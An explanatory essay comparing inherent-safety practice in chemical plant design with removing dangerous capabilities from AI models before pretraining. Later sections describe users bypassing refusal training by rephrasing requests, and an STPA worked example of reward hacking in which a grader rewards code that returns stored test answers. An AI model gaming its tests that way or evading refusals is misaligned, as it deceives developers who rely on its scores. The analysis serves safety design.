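# Can AI hazards be known early enough to be designed out?

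## What it means to design a hazard out, and when an AI model is designed

Inherent safety is an approach to engineering in which designers remove or reduce a system's hazards instead of adding devices and rules to control them. It began in the chemical industry. Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, trace it to a 1978 paper by the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, written four years after a leak from a badly engineered bypass caused an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England. The explosion was so severe because the plant held a large stock of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, above its normal boiling point. Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, summarized the lesson as "what you don't have, can't leak". The plant held much of its cyclohexane only because the process converted little of its raw material on each pass and had to recirculate the rest.

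Developers of AI models face a similar choice. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write software and answer scientific questions, and some of the same abilities would help a person carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. Developers can put controls around such an ability or try to build a model that never has it. The second option requires knowledge that may not exist yet, because many abilities are discovered only once there is a model to test.

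### Removing a hazard and controlling it

A hazard is a property or condition that can cause harm. Risk also counts how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Heikkilä (1999), in *Inherent safety in process plant design*, treats it as a product:

risk = probability of an incident × its consequences

A designer can therefore lower a risk without changing the hazard. The Mary Kay O'Connor Process Safety Center's *Challenges in Implementing Inherent Safety Principles in New and Existing Chemical Processes* (2002) explains this with an example from Kletz. Falling on the stairs is one of the most common accidents at home. Handrails, non-slip surfaces, good lighting and a gate for children all lower the risk but leave the stairs in place. Building a bungalow instead removes the hazard, because it has no stairs.

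Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, explains that a hazard belongs to a material or to the conditions of its use, so nobody can eliminate it without changing one or the other. Other measures only control the hazard, and Hendershot sorts them into three kinds, using a lawn mower as the example. The deck over the blade is passive, because it works by being there. A switch that disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle is active, because it has to detect something and respond. Steel-toed shoes are procedural, because someone has to remember to wear them. The inherent solution is a string trimmer, which has no blade. The inherent measure is usually the most reliable of the four, and the procedural one the least. Kletz ranks even passive protection below inherent safety. Fire insulation, for example, needs nobody to switch it on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance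 crew can remove it and forget to put it back.

One large class of AI hazards consists of dangerous capabilities, which are things a model can do that would contribute substantially to serious harm. A model has a capability even if it fails when a tester asks plainly, as long as it succeeds when the tester words the request better, allows several attempts or supplies a tool. Trying to bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* treats it as a way to avoid underestimating what a model can do. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a capability is absent, unless the testers tried hard to elicit it.

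In Hendershot's terms, a filter that blocks a model's harmful outputs is an active control. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is harder to classify because it changes the model itself, but the harmful capability generally remains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, notes that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Refusal training therefore looks more like a way to reduce the risk than a way to remove the hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that a frontier model is safe enough, calls elimination the first line of defence but acknowledges that it may not always be possible because developing such models is so complex. In that case, developers fall back on making the harm less likely or less severe.

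### Early choices and late knowledge

Kletz drew the timing problem as a curve, which Heikkilä reproduces. It shows opportunities to install inherently safer features falling throughout a project, from concept through flowsheet, piping and instrument diagram, detailed design, construction and start-up to operation. At the concept stage nobody has built or ordered anything, so choosing a different chemical route requires little more than a change on paper. Later, as Murphy and Ackroyd point out, it is often difficult to change a solvent, a raw material or even a heat-transfer fluid. Once the plant is operating, changing its basic design is like turning a two-storey house into a bungalow.

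As the opportunity shown by Kletz's curve shrinks, knowledge of the process grows. According to Heikkilä, engineers in preliminary design know the raw materials, products and by-products, the rough capacity, the main steps, and an approximate range of temperature and pressure. They get data on individual pieces of equipment during basic engineering, and data on how the process actually performs at start-up. The standard tools for finding hazards need this later information. In a hazard and operability study, for instance, a team goes through a plant vessel by vessel and pipe by pipe and asks what would happen if there were more flow than intended, less flow, or reverse flow. The method is powerful but needs finished diagrams, and Heikkilä observes that by then it is too late for major changes. Chemical engineers have partly solved this problem with safety indices, which are scores they can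 calculate from the rough facts of an early design.

They also have the advantage that a chemist can characterize the hazards of a substance using a gram of it, before anyone designs the tank that will hold tonnes. Hazard characterization means finding out what a hazard is, under which conditions it appears and how large it is. Heikkilä lists laboratory screening of chemicals for toxicity, instability and explosibility under research and development, before there is a proper flowsheet.

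### The stages of building a model

A model developer can't test a small sample of the finished model before building it. The closest substitute is a smaller model of the same design, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. How much this matters depends on what the developer has already decided when testing begins.

**Data.** Developers start by collecting and cleaning an enormous body of text, code and other material. At this stage they can leave things out, including documents that contain dangerous knowledge, which is called data filtering. The effort lies in finding those documents. Deleting a document from the dataset after a model has trained on it does not change the model.

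**Architecture and size.** The developer then chooses the architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers and connections that process the input, and the number of parameters, the values that training sets. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents these choices in unusual detail for a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest model has about 375 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token (a word or fragment of a word). Because the main training run takes most of the computing power, the team made its key decisions beforehand, using small-scale experiments. Changing the number of layers or parameters afterwards would normally mean a new run.

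**Pretraining** is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across the whole body of data and acquires most of its knowledge. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the whole job of training an open model with 32 billion parameters took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips and cost roughly $2.75 million. Pretraining and the shorter stages that directly extend it took about 47 of those days. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an even larger share for a cheaper model, with about 235,000 of some 250,000 chip-hours spent on pretraining and about 4,000 on all the stages after the base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

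These figures are the reason to place a model's design freeze at the start of the main pretraining run. A design freeze is the point after which a designer can change a basic choice only by redoing most of the work. For a model the freeze is not quite complete, because the data mix can still change during the run. The K2-Horizon team changed the data mix of its largest model after about 7 trillion tokens, then trained the same weights (the parameters as trained so far) on another 8 trillion without changing the architecture. Had the team learned of a hazard when it made the change, it could have kept the relevant material out of the remaining training, but it would have had to start again to undo the effect of the earlier data.

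**Post-training** turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent, using examples of good answers and rewards for successful behaviour. It is comparatively quick to redo. Ettinger and colleagues ran each of their post-training stages several times with different settings, all within about 9 days, and post-training the largest K2-Horizon model took 13.3 days. A developer who finds a problem at this stage can repeat it from the pretrained model, but the model will still have whatever it picked up in pretraining.

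Capabilities also keep growing after the freeze, because late training takes relatively little compute. Between pretraining and post-training, the K2-Horizon team put its largest model through four stages of "mid-training" on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. The model scored 70.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, after the first stage and 84.9% after the fourth. The last three stages used only about 5% of all the tokens on which the model had trained by then. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, while earlier ones came mostly from larger models and more data. To know at the freeze what the final system will be able to do, a developer also has to predict the effect of all this later work.

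**Scaffolding** comes next. It is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other agents to work with. Changing it takes ordinary programming and doesn't require training the model. Outsiders can build it too, so someone may later write better scaffolding than the developer tested.

**Release.** If the developer keeps the weights and sells access, it can still retrain the model, add filters or withdraw it. Publishing the weights is a second freeze, harder to undo than the first, because the developer cannot recall them. Anyone who downloads them can also remove safeguards more easily and train the model further.

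In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards. They controlled the hazard instead of removing it, as one would expect when developers are assessing a model they have already built.

### Three conditions for design-stage elimination

Design-stage elimination means removing a hazard through a choice made before the plant is built or the model trained. It succeeds only if three conditions hold:

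1. Somebody has named the hazard before the design freeze.
2. The designer can trace the hazard to something within the designer's control.
3. Changing that thing removes the hazard, and the hazard stays removed.

Murphy and Ackroyd describe a small case in chemistry that meets them all. Chemists who made acid chlorides with thionyl chloride traditionally used dimethylformamide as a catalyst. They discovered that it reacted with the chlorinating agent to form a potent carcinogen. They then knew the hazard and its source, and they could choose a different catalyst. The carcinogen does not form with triethylamine, and it will not form later unless someone switches back to dimethylformamide.

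Hazards often go undiscovered for a long time. Hendershot recounts how a pipe burst at a plant that made methyl isothiocyanate. The staff had left the heated pipe full after a transfer, as their procedures had told them to do for more than 20 years. Laboratory work then revealed a decomposition reaction that nobody had known about. The plant's designers could not have removed the hazard without first discovering that reaction. Chlorofluorocarbons are a larger example. Engineers introduced them in the 1930s as a safe alternative to toxic or flammable refrigerants, and people learned only much later that they damage the ozone layer.

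The burst pipe also shows why it matters to trace a hazard to its source. The investigators knew to keep water out only after the laboratory found that water promoted the reaction. They had first guessed that liquid had expanded between two closed valves, and if they had acted on that guess, they would have fixed the wrong thing. With an AI model, tracing can fail in two ways. The developer may be unable to tell which part of the data or training produces a capability. Or the source may be clear but belong to someone else, as when a capability appears only with scaffolding that a user has written.

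Removing a hazard can fail even when its source is known. The model may learn the same capability from other material, or a user with access to the weights may train it back in. A change can also introduce a new hazard. In Hendershot's example, a plant that replaces a flammable, toxic solvent with carbon dioxide must then run at high temperature and pressure. The original hazard is still gone, but the designer has to weigh the new one against that gain.

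A hazard can be designed out only if all three conditions hold. If nobody has named the hazard, a designer has no reason to change anything to prevent it. If the hazard has a name but no known source, the designer does not know what to change. And if the change does not work or does not last, people still face the hazard. Moderate doubts about each condition therefore compound. A developer who is 80% confident of each condition, given that the earlier ones hold, should be only about 51% confident that all three hold (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

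A design that falls short of eliminating a hazard can still be worthwhile. Hendershot makes reduction the designer's second goal, for cases where complete removal is impossible. In one of his examples, a plant replaced pure ammonia with a 28% solution in water, which cut the distance a hazardous cloud could travel downwind by a factor of up to ten. In another, some home refrigerators run on as little as 120 grams of flammable isobutane. Both hazards remain and still need controls, but there is less hazard to control.

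A developer might hope for the same from a model with less knowledge of a dangerous subject, or one that takes more skill and money to misuse. But while halving the ammonia in a tank halves the largest possible leak, there is no general reason to expect that removing half the documents on a subject from a model's training data will halve its capability. A partial measure in AI therefore deserves credit only for the reduction that someone has measured.

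## How chemical engineers judge hazards before a plant is designed

Safety indices let chemical engineers judge a design while, according to Kletz's curve, they still have room to change it. Engineers can use the indices to find many hazards early, working from figures that a chemist can look up or measure in a laboratory. The indices miss hazards that nobody has discovered and known hazards that the designers never look up.

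### What engineers know at each stage

Heikkilä sets out what a design team knows at each stage of a project and which safety methods that knowledge supports:

| Stage | What the team knows | Methods it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Properties of the chemicals, their reactions and interactions, a first idea of the process | Laboratory screening of chemicals, reactions and impurities; pilot plant tests |
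| Preliminary design | Flowsheet, material and energy balances, operating conditions, a sketch of the layout | Inherent safety indices; coarse versions of later methods |
| Basic engineering | Final flowsheets, piping and instrument diagrams, process data on each piece of equipment | Hazard and operability study, fire and explosion indices, fault trees |
| Detailed engineering | Full specifications of equipment, piping, instruments and controls | The same methods, with better data |
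| Construction and start-up | The plant as built, first operating experience | "What-if" reviews and checklists |
| Operation | Operating data and experience | Hazard and operability study, fire and explosion indices, fault trees |

In a full hazard and operability study, engineers ask what would happen with more, less or reverse flow in every pipe, so they cannot start until they have the diagrams from basic engineering. By then, they have already settled the raw materials, the sequence of reactions and the main equipment. If the study shows that the solvent is a hazard, replacing it may require different temperatures, new separation equipment and new diagrams, so the team has a strong reason to keep it and add a safeguard.

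The study also steers teams towards safeguards, because they assume that any departure from the design conditions is undesirable and look for ways to prevent it. Kletz suggested asking the same questions about the flowsheet, at the preliminary stage, and treating each departure as a possible improvement. "Less temperature" would then be a suggestion to run the process cooler. Heikkilä found almost no published results from such studies, and few engineers carried them out at the time.

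The industry's older scoring systems also come too late. To calculate the Dow Fire and Explosion Hazard Index for a section of a plant, an engineer multiplies a factor for the most hazardous material there by a factor for the hazards of the process. The calculation requires a site plan, the quantities of material and the types of equipment, and much of this information doesn't exist during preliminary design.

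### Scoring a process from rough facts

In 1993 Edwards and Lawrence published an index for this earlier stage, the Prototype Index of Inherent Safety. Engineers use it to compare process routes, meaning the raw materials and the sequence of reaction steps that lead to a product. They listed sixteen properties that a team knows when it chooses a route, and used seven. Inventory (the amount of material in the plant), flammability, explosiveness and toxicity make up a chemical score. Temperature, pressure and yield make up a process score. Edwards and Lawrence divided each property's possible values into ranges and gave each range a number, and the index is the sum of these numbers. A low yield worsens a route's score because the plant then has to hold more material, as at Flixborough.

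Heikkilä objected that this index concentrates on the reaction, although the rest of a plant usually contains most of the equipment. Heikkilä's own Inherent Safety Index drops yield, since inventory already reflects it, and adds the heat of the reactions, corrosiveness, unintended reactions between chemicals, the type of equipment and the structure of the process. An engineer calculates it as follows, and a lower total means a safer design:

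chemical index = heat of main reaction + heat of side reactions + chemical interaction + (flammability + explosiveness + toxicity) + corrosiveness

process index = inventory + temperature + pressure + equipment + process structure

total index = chemical index + process index

The engineer scores each term at its worst value anywhere in the section under study. For the three terms in brackets, they add up each substance's scores and use the highest sum. The maximum total for the main process area is 50.

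Most of the scores come straight from tables of properties. The toxicity score, for example, depends on the concentration in air that workers can breathe over an eight-hour day without harm. A substance with a limit above 10,000 parts per million scores 0, and the score rises by one for each tenfold drop in the limit, up to 6 for substances at or below 0.1 parts per million. Inventory has to be estimated, because nobody has sized the vessels yet. The engineer works out the flow of material from the planned capacity and assumes that each vessel holds one hour's worth.

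Equipment had no property to look up, so Heikkilä used the distances that insurers and design handbooks recommend between units. In four such sources the average distance for furnaces ranged from 11 to almost 16 metres, while heat exchangers needed between 2 and 8. Accident statistics were harder to use because they conflicted. In one set of large losses, heaters and boilers were involved in 15% and reactors in 3%. In another, heaters and boilers had caused 2% and reactors 13%. Heikkilä suggests that the second set recorded only the primary cause, whereas a furnace often contributes by igniting a leak from something else. Furnaces therefore score 4 and reactors 2 or 3, but these scores depend on how the evidence was interpreted.

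The weights also involve judgement. Toxicity can contribute up to 6 points and corrosiveness only 2, partly because eight process-safety experts had ranked the importance of different properties in an earlier survey. Hendershot criticized total scores because whoever builds the index decides in advance how much toxicity counts the same as a given amount of pressure. Heikkilä replied that any total needs weights, and that totals cannot be compared if every user chooses different ones. A total helps designers sort many designs, but two designs with equal totals can have very different hazards, and Heikkilä advises designers to study the separate scores before they decide.

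### A worked example

Heikkilä applied the index to a plant that makes 100,000 tonnes of acetic acid a year from methanol and carbon monoxide. The two columns below give scores for the plant's reaction section and for the section that purifies the product by distillation.

| Term | Possible scores | Reaction section | Distillation section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat of main reaction | 0–4 | 1 (about 300 joules per gram) | 0 (no reaction) |
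| Heat of side reactions | 0–4 | 2 (about 1,000 joules per gram) | 0 (no reaction) |
| Chemical interaction | 0–4 | 4 (methanol with hydriodic acid) | 4 (methyl iodide with hydriodic acid) |
| Flammability, explosiveness and toxicity | 0–14 | 10 (carbon monoxide) | 7 (acetic acid) |
| Corrosiveness | 0–2 | 2 (needs a special alloy) | 2 (needs a special alloy) |
| Inventory | 0–5 | 3 (100 tonnes) | 3 (100 tonnes) |
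| Temperature | 0–4 | 2 (175 °C) | 2 (155 °C) |
| Pressure | 0–4 | 2 (30 bar) | 0 (4 bar) |
| Equipment | 0–4 | 3 (gas compressor) | 1 (distillation tower) |
| Total without process structure | 0–45 | 29 | 19 |

An engineer can work out carbon monoxide's score of 10 from Heikkilä's tables and standard reference data before a plant is designed. The gas gets 4 points because it is very flammable, 3 because it can explode at a wide range of concentrations (about 12% to 74% in air), and 3 because the safe limit for workers is a few tens of parts per million.

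The reaction section scores ten points more than the distillation section. Carbon monoxide accounts for three of those points, the heat of the reactions for three more, and pressure and equipment for two each. A designer can't replace one section with the other, but can use the scores to see where a change would help most. The inventory score is less useful for this comparison, because both sections are scored on the 100 tonnes held by all seven vessels together.

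To compare rival routes to acetic acid, Heikkilä scored only the process structure, which covers how the parts of a plant work together. No formula exists for scoring it, so an engineer searches a database of accidents and design recommendations for similar plants. A structure that follows a recognized standard scores 0, one that is neutral or has no safety data scores 2, and one with a major accident on record scores 5. The search found an explosion at a plant that used the methanol route, but static electricity had caused it while a tank was filling, which could happen in many processes. For the butane oxidation route, the search found a fire and an explosion that both involved the chemicals of that process. The explosion killed three people and injured 37. The methanol route scored 2 and the butane route scored 5.

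Three accidents are weak evidence for choosing between two technologies, and Heikkilä offered the search only as a demonstration. The scale also doesn't account for how many plants have used a process or for how long, so an old process has had more chances to score badly. A new process with an undiscovered hazard scores 2, the same as a process that engineers have examined and found unremarkable.

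In a second case study, a computer searched for a design with a low score. The plant was to make latex by emulsion polymerization, a reaction that gives off heat and uses highly flammable liquids. The choice of product determined the chemicals, which left 14 design choices, such as the type of reactor and the method of moving liquids. Heikkilä reports that the search typically began with randomly generated designs scoring 28 to 30 and arrived at one scoring 16. In this design, the operator feeds the reactor gradually, so the raw material starts reacting at once and little of it accumulates. There is no tank for mixing the ingredients beforehand, and liquids flow downhill where possible, so the plant needs fewer pumps. These changes are sensible by Kletz's principles, but the drop in score is less impressive than it looks because an experienced engineer would not have started from a random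 design.

### Little use and little confirmation

Researchers have kept producing indices. Park, Pasman and El-Halwagi (2022), in *Progress in Inherently Safer Design for Chemical Processes*, counted 73 tools for assessing inherent safety: 22 that score hazards, 33 that estimate risk, and 18 that also weigh safety against cost. They found much literature on inherently safer design but "only scarce application", much the same complaint Heikkilä had made 23 years earlier.

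One likely reason, according to Park and colleagues, is that designers at the early stage lack process details, data on chemical properties and practical guidance. They also cite a lack of research on how much money inherently safer design saves. More elaborate tools don't necessarily help. A 2021 method models an accident as a network of about 135 linked variables and relies on experts to estimate many of the probabilities. Park and colleagues do not expect designers to adopt it easily.

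It is also uncertain whether the indices measure the right things. To find out, Park's group studied 94 incidents that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, had described in detail. For each incident, they looked for data on 12 chemical properties and 5 process conditions, along with the circumstances and the damage. If certain properties had appeared often in the worst accidents, an index could have given them more weight. But so many values were missing from both the investigation reports and the chemical databases that the group could draw no firm conclusions about the key indicators or their weights. The indices may still rank designs correctly, but the accident record has neither confirmed nor refuted them.

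The same group then worked on the missing data. They fitted simple formulas that predict a compound's fire properties from its atoms and its boiling point. One predicts the flash point, the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour to ignite. For a compound of carbon and hydrogen it reduces to

flash point ≈ 2.7735 − 1.8443 × (number of carbon atoms) + 0.7665 × (boiling point)

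with both temperatures in kelvin. Cyclohexane, the liquid that leaked at Flixborough, has six carbon atoms and boils at about 354 K. The formula gives 263 K, or −10 °C, while the measured value is around −20 °C. An error of ten degrees would matter to someone storing the liquid in a cold warehouse, but it makes no difference to Heikkilä's flammability score, which is 3 either way. A rough prediction is therefore good enough for choosing between routes. Park and colleagues expect mixtures to be harder, because their properties do not simply follow the proportions of the ingredients and researchers have published fewer measurements of them.

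### Hazards that nobody knew

Chlorofluorocarbons would have done well on any of these indices. Before the 1930s, refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide, methyl chloride and similar refrigerants, which could poison people or catch fire when they leaked. Methyl chloride would get about 8 of the 14 hazard points on Heikkilä's scales for flammability, explosiveness and toxicity. Dichlorodifluoromethane, one of the most common chlorofluorocarbons, would get 2. It does not burn or explode, and the exposure limit for workers is 1,000 parts per million. It was inherently safer than the earlier refrigerants by every measure that engineers then used.

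In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone. These gases hardly react with anything near the ground, which made them safe in a kitchen but also lets them survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

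More thorough work with the methods of the 1930s would probably not have prevented this. An engineer could have tested the gases for fire, explosion and poisoning and correctly found almost no danger. No index included damage to the stratosphere, because nobody knew a refrigerant could cause it. Making the existing scores more precise can't solve this kind of problem.

The replacements have brought back some of the old hazards. Heikkilä, citing Hendershot, notes that the alternatives are safer for the environment in the long run but often more flammable or more acutely toxic. Isobutane would score about 7 on the same three scales. It can still be the better choice, particularly in the small amounts that a home refrigerator needs. But someone has to weigh a small risk of fire against damage to the atmosphere, which can't be done with an index that adds up points for fire and poisoning.

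### Hazards that nobody looked up

Designers also miss hazards that others have already described. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) examined 167 serious incidents in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001 in which a chemical reaction ran out of control. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people. More than 90% involved hazards documented in literature available to the industry. The Board had some information about causes for only 37 incidents, and the hazard was previously unknown in just one of these. Inadequate evaluation of the hazard contributed to 16 of the 37, and failure to identify it contributed to 9.

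The Board drew on more than 40 incomplete sources and warned against inferring accident rates or trends from them. The 90% figure also does not separate hazards published before the accident from those published because of it. The Board counted only sudden events, so its data could not have included a slow harm like ozone loss. The study supports the narrower conclusion that most known runaway reactions in American industry involved chemistry that somebody had already described.

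Many companies made little use of the available tools and data. In a U.S. Chemical Safety Board survey, five of nine companies considered computer tools for predicting dangerous reactions "not valuable". In a trade association's survey, only two of ten companies used test data to identify reactive hazards. One firm had compiled more than 60,000 test results, but companies seldom shared such data, citing legal liability, trade secrets and the need for an expert to interpret the results.

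Official ratings gave little warning either. The National Fire Protection Association rates chemicals from 0 to 4 for instability, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration used ratings of 3 and 4 to decide which reactive chemicals its process safety rules would cover. Only about 10% of the 167 incidents involved chemicals with those ratings. In 36% the chemical had no published rating, and in another 21% it was rated 0, meaning it is normally stable even in a fire.

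The association had designed its ratings to help firefighters. They describe how unstable a substance is by itself or, in some cases, in contact with water. The list that the regulators used covered 325 chemicals, while more than 200,000 appear on national and international regulatory lists. A missing rating therefore meant that nobody had rated the chemical, but under the rules it had the same effect as a low one.

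Two accidents show why rating each chemical separately is not enough. At Napp Technologies in New Jersey in 1995, workers were blending aluminium powder, rated 1, with sodium hydrosulfite, rated 2. Water got into the blender, probably through a mechanical failure, and the resulting explosion and fire killed five employees. Neither ingredient was on the regulators' list. The association had not rated the blend, but the company that ordered it had given it a 3 on its own safety data sheet. At Whitehall Leather in Michigan in 1999, a supervisor mistook a delivery of sodium hydrosulfide for another chemical and sent the driver to the wrong tank. The sodium hydrosulfide reacted with ferrous sulfate in the tank, and neither of the two had a rating. The reaction produced hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas, which killed the driver.

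The U.S. Chemical Safety Board attributed 36% of the incidents to incompatible chemicals coming into contact and 35% to runaway reactions. Only a quarter took place in a reactor, where one would expect a dangerous reaction. Many of the others happened in storage tanks, drums, mixers and dryers. At a BP Amoco plant in Georgia in 2001, workers discarded molten plastic into a waste vessel during a failed start-up. The outside of the plastic hardened and blocked the vents, while the core stayed hot and kept decomposing. Gas built up until the vessel failed as workers were opening it, killing three of them. BP Amoco had not known about the reaction because it had not adequately identified the hazard while developing the process.

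The Board concluded that lists of single chemicals are an inadequate basis for regulation, because reactivity depends on what a chemical is mixed with and on temperature, pressure, concentration and quantity. It recommended that companies examine these factors, including how fast a reaction produces heat or gas and what a contaminant would do. Heikkilä's chemical interaction term partly covers them, since it scores the worst unintended reaction between substances in the plant. Most of the companies in the Board's survey that checked for incompatible chemicals did so in pairs. Twenty chemicals form 190 pairs but 1,140 groups of three, and each combination may react differently as the temperature changes.

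Industry groups had opposed wider rules in 1996, arguing that the costs would be high and fall largely on small businesses, with little benefit. A small company can apply a list without hiring a specialist, whereas the alternatives that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board considered need experts to carry out the analysis and to check it. But even adding every chemical rated 1 or 2 to the list would have covered less than half of the chemicals in the 167 incidents.

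Looking up a hazard helps only if engineers use that knowledge in the design. Hydroxylamine was on the regulators' list with a rating of 3 when Concept Sciences, a company in Pennsylvania, made its first full-scale batch in 1999. The solution in one tank had reached 86% concentration when it exploded, killing five people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the company had not adequately accounted for the known danger in the process design or the operators' instructions.

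### What chemists have and AI developers lack

Chemists can judge hazards early largely because many hazardous properties belong to the substance itself. Once somebody has measured the flash point of cyclohexane, later designers can use the figure before their plant exists. An AI model's capabilities, by contrast, come from its data, size and training together, so developers can't look up how much a given set of documents will contribute to a dangerous capability in a new model. Measurements of a capability are also less settled, because the result depends on how hard testers try to elicit it.

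Chemists can also fill gaps in their tables cheaply. In the simplest screening test, they heat a small sample and record the temperature at which it begins to release energy. By a common rule, a material is stable enough if that temperature is at least 100 °C above the highest temperature the process would reach if something went wrong. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the test does not measure gas or pressure, and the sample size and heating rate can change the result. If a material looks doubtful, chemists move on to larger and more expensive tests.

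Small tests can mislead in chemistry too. A small sample loses heat quickly to its surroundings, while a full tank retains it, so a reaction that fades out in the laboratory can run away in the plant. But chemists understand why this happens, and they have built instruments that prevent most of the heat loss, so that a small sample behaves more like a full tank. A developer who tests a small AI model has no equally reliable way to predict how a larger one will behave, at least for specific dangerous capabilities.

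AI developers face a problem most like that of predicting reactive hazards, which is what chemists do worst. Reactive hazards depend on how chemicals are combined and under what conditions. Similarly, some AI hazards appear only when someone connects a model to tools or to other models. Testing each chemical or model separately will therefore miss some hazards.

Developers can more easily anticipate hazards that somebody has already found. If testers have measured a dangerous capability in an earlier model, or criminals have already misused one, the developer of the next model can find that out by searching before pretraining. Missing it would be like overlooking a dangerous reaction that is already in the chemical literature, and the remedy is to make someone responsible for looking. A search can't reveal a hazard that nobody has discovered yet, as ozone loss was when CFCs were introduced,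 so a developer also needs some way to respond to hazards that turn up later. A developer's list of hazards also needs a separate mark for capabilities that nobody has tested, so that readers don't assume those capabilities pose no hazard.

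## Listing an AI model's hazards and tracing each to its source

A developer can draft most of a hazard list before training a model by thinking through how people could do harm, drawing on lists that companies already use, and using results from tests of earlier models. Tracing each hazard to its source is harder, because a developer may know that the next model could help with cyberattacks without knowing which documents or training tasks would give it that skill.

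### Where the entries come from

A threat model describes who or what could cause a particular harm, the steps involved, and where an AI model would help. The steps matter because an AI model may help with only some of them. To break into a computer, for example, an attacker must find a flaw in its software, write code that exploits the flaw, and get that code onto the machine. An AI model that can only draft convincing emails helps only with the last step.

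*Alignment Risk Update* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, applies the approach to harm that a model called Mythos Preview might cause through misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what its developer intended. It sets out a threat model with specific pathways to harm, then covers experience with earlier models and potential sources of misalignment.

Developers can also take entries from safety frameworks, which are company policies that set capability thresholds and the safeguards a model needs once it passes them. OpenAI's framework has a High level and a Critical level above it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity can, given suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop new attacks on them without step-by-step direction. For chemical and biological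 weapons, Anthropic separates help with known weapons (CB-1) from help with new ones (CB-2). It treated its model Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but with much less confidence than for earlier models.

Testers can work with entries like these, which describe what a finished model can do, but the entries don't identify what gave it those abilities. A chemical company in the same position would list "poisonous gas escapes" without naming the gas.

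Test results from the previous model show which hazards on the list are becoming urgent. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players break into practice systems. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In December, OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High level for cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex reached it in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in September. OpenAI had given a similar warning about biological weapons in June 2025, a month before it released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High.

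These warnings were right, but even a correct warning can come too late to change a model's design. OpenAI had almost certainly finished pretraining the model behind ChatGPT Agent by June 2025, so a warning that month could affect only the safeguards. The December warning may have come early enough to affect the design of Astra, which appeared nine months later.

### Taking one hazard through a structured analysis

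In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) points out that the leading AI companies' frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no systematic method of finding hazards. Mylius proposes system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation, rail and the car industry. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed.

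Unlike a hazard and operability study, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) can start early. It needs only a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives, which a developer can draw before training. Reward hacking, in which a model games its measure of success, illustrates the four stages of the analysis well because the developer builds that measure.

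Suppose a developer plans to train a coding model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts programming tasks, a grading program runs tests on its solutions, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score.

The analysts first list losses, which are outcomes they want to avoid, such as customers relying on software that does not work. They then list hazards, the conditions that could lead to those losses. One hazard is that training rewards solutions that pass the tests without doing the task. The analysts restate this hazard as a constraint that training must not reward such solutions.

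**Control structure.** Engineers write the tasks and tests. The grader scores the model's solutions, the training program adjusts the model, and reviewers can withdraw a faulty task. The grader receives the test results but not the code, and the reviewers read only a sample of the code.

**Unsafe control actions.** For each action in the diagram, the analysts consider four ways it could contribute to the hazard. For the grader's reward they might write:

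| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| The action is missing | The grader gives nothing for a correct solution that the tests did not anticipate, so the model learns to fit the tests |
| The action itself is unsafe | The grader rewards code that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers |
| The timing is wrong | The grader has rewarded thousands of such solutions before the reviewers withdraw the task |
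| The duration is wrong | Training continues on tasks the model can't solve, so that exploiting a faulty test is the only way to score |

Finally, the analysts work out **loss scenarios**, which explain how each of these could happen. The grader might reward stored answers because it never examines the code. The reviewers might have approved the task after trying it on a weaker model, which did not find the trick. Each scenario leads to something the developer can change. Here, the developer could keep some tests hidden, let the grader inspect the code, and review the tasks again as the model improves.

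The developer can make all these choices before the run. But these choices may not remove reward hacking, because a more capable model may find a flaw in the new tests too.

There is some evidence that the method works. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. They judged that the analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if someone had done it beforehand, but they already knew about the incidents when they made that judgement. Mylius's own demonstration on an AI system started from 18 hazards assumed to come from an existing threat model, so it is better evidence that STPA can trace known hazards to their causes than that it can discover new ones.

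It also treats the model as one box in a diagram. Analysts could write "the grader rewards cheating" without having seen a model, but the diagram would give them no reason to suspect that a model that learns to cheat at programming might also become hostile in unrelated conversations.

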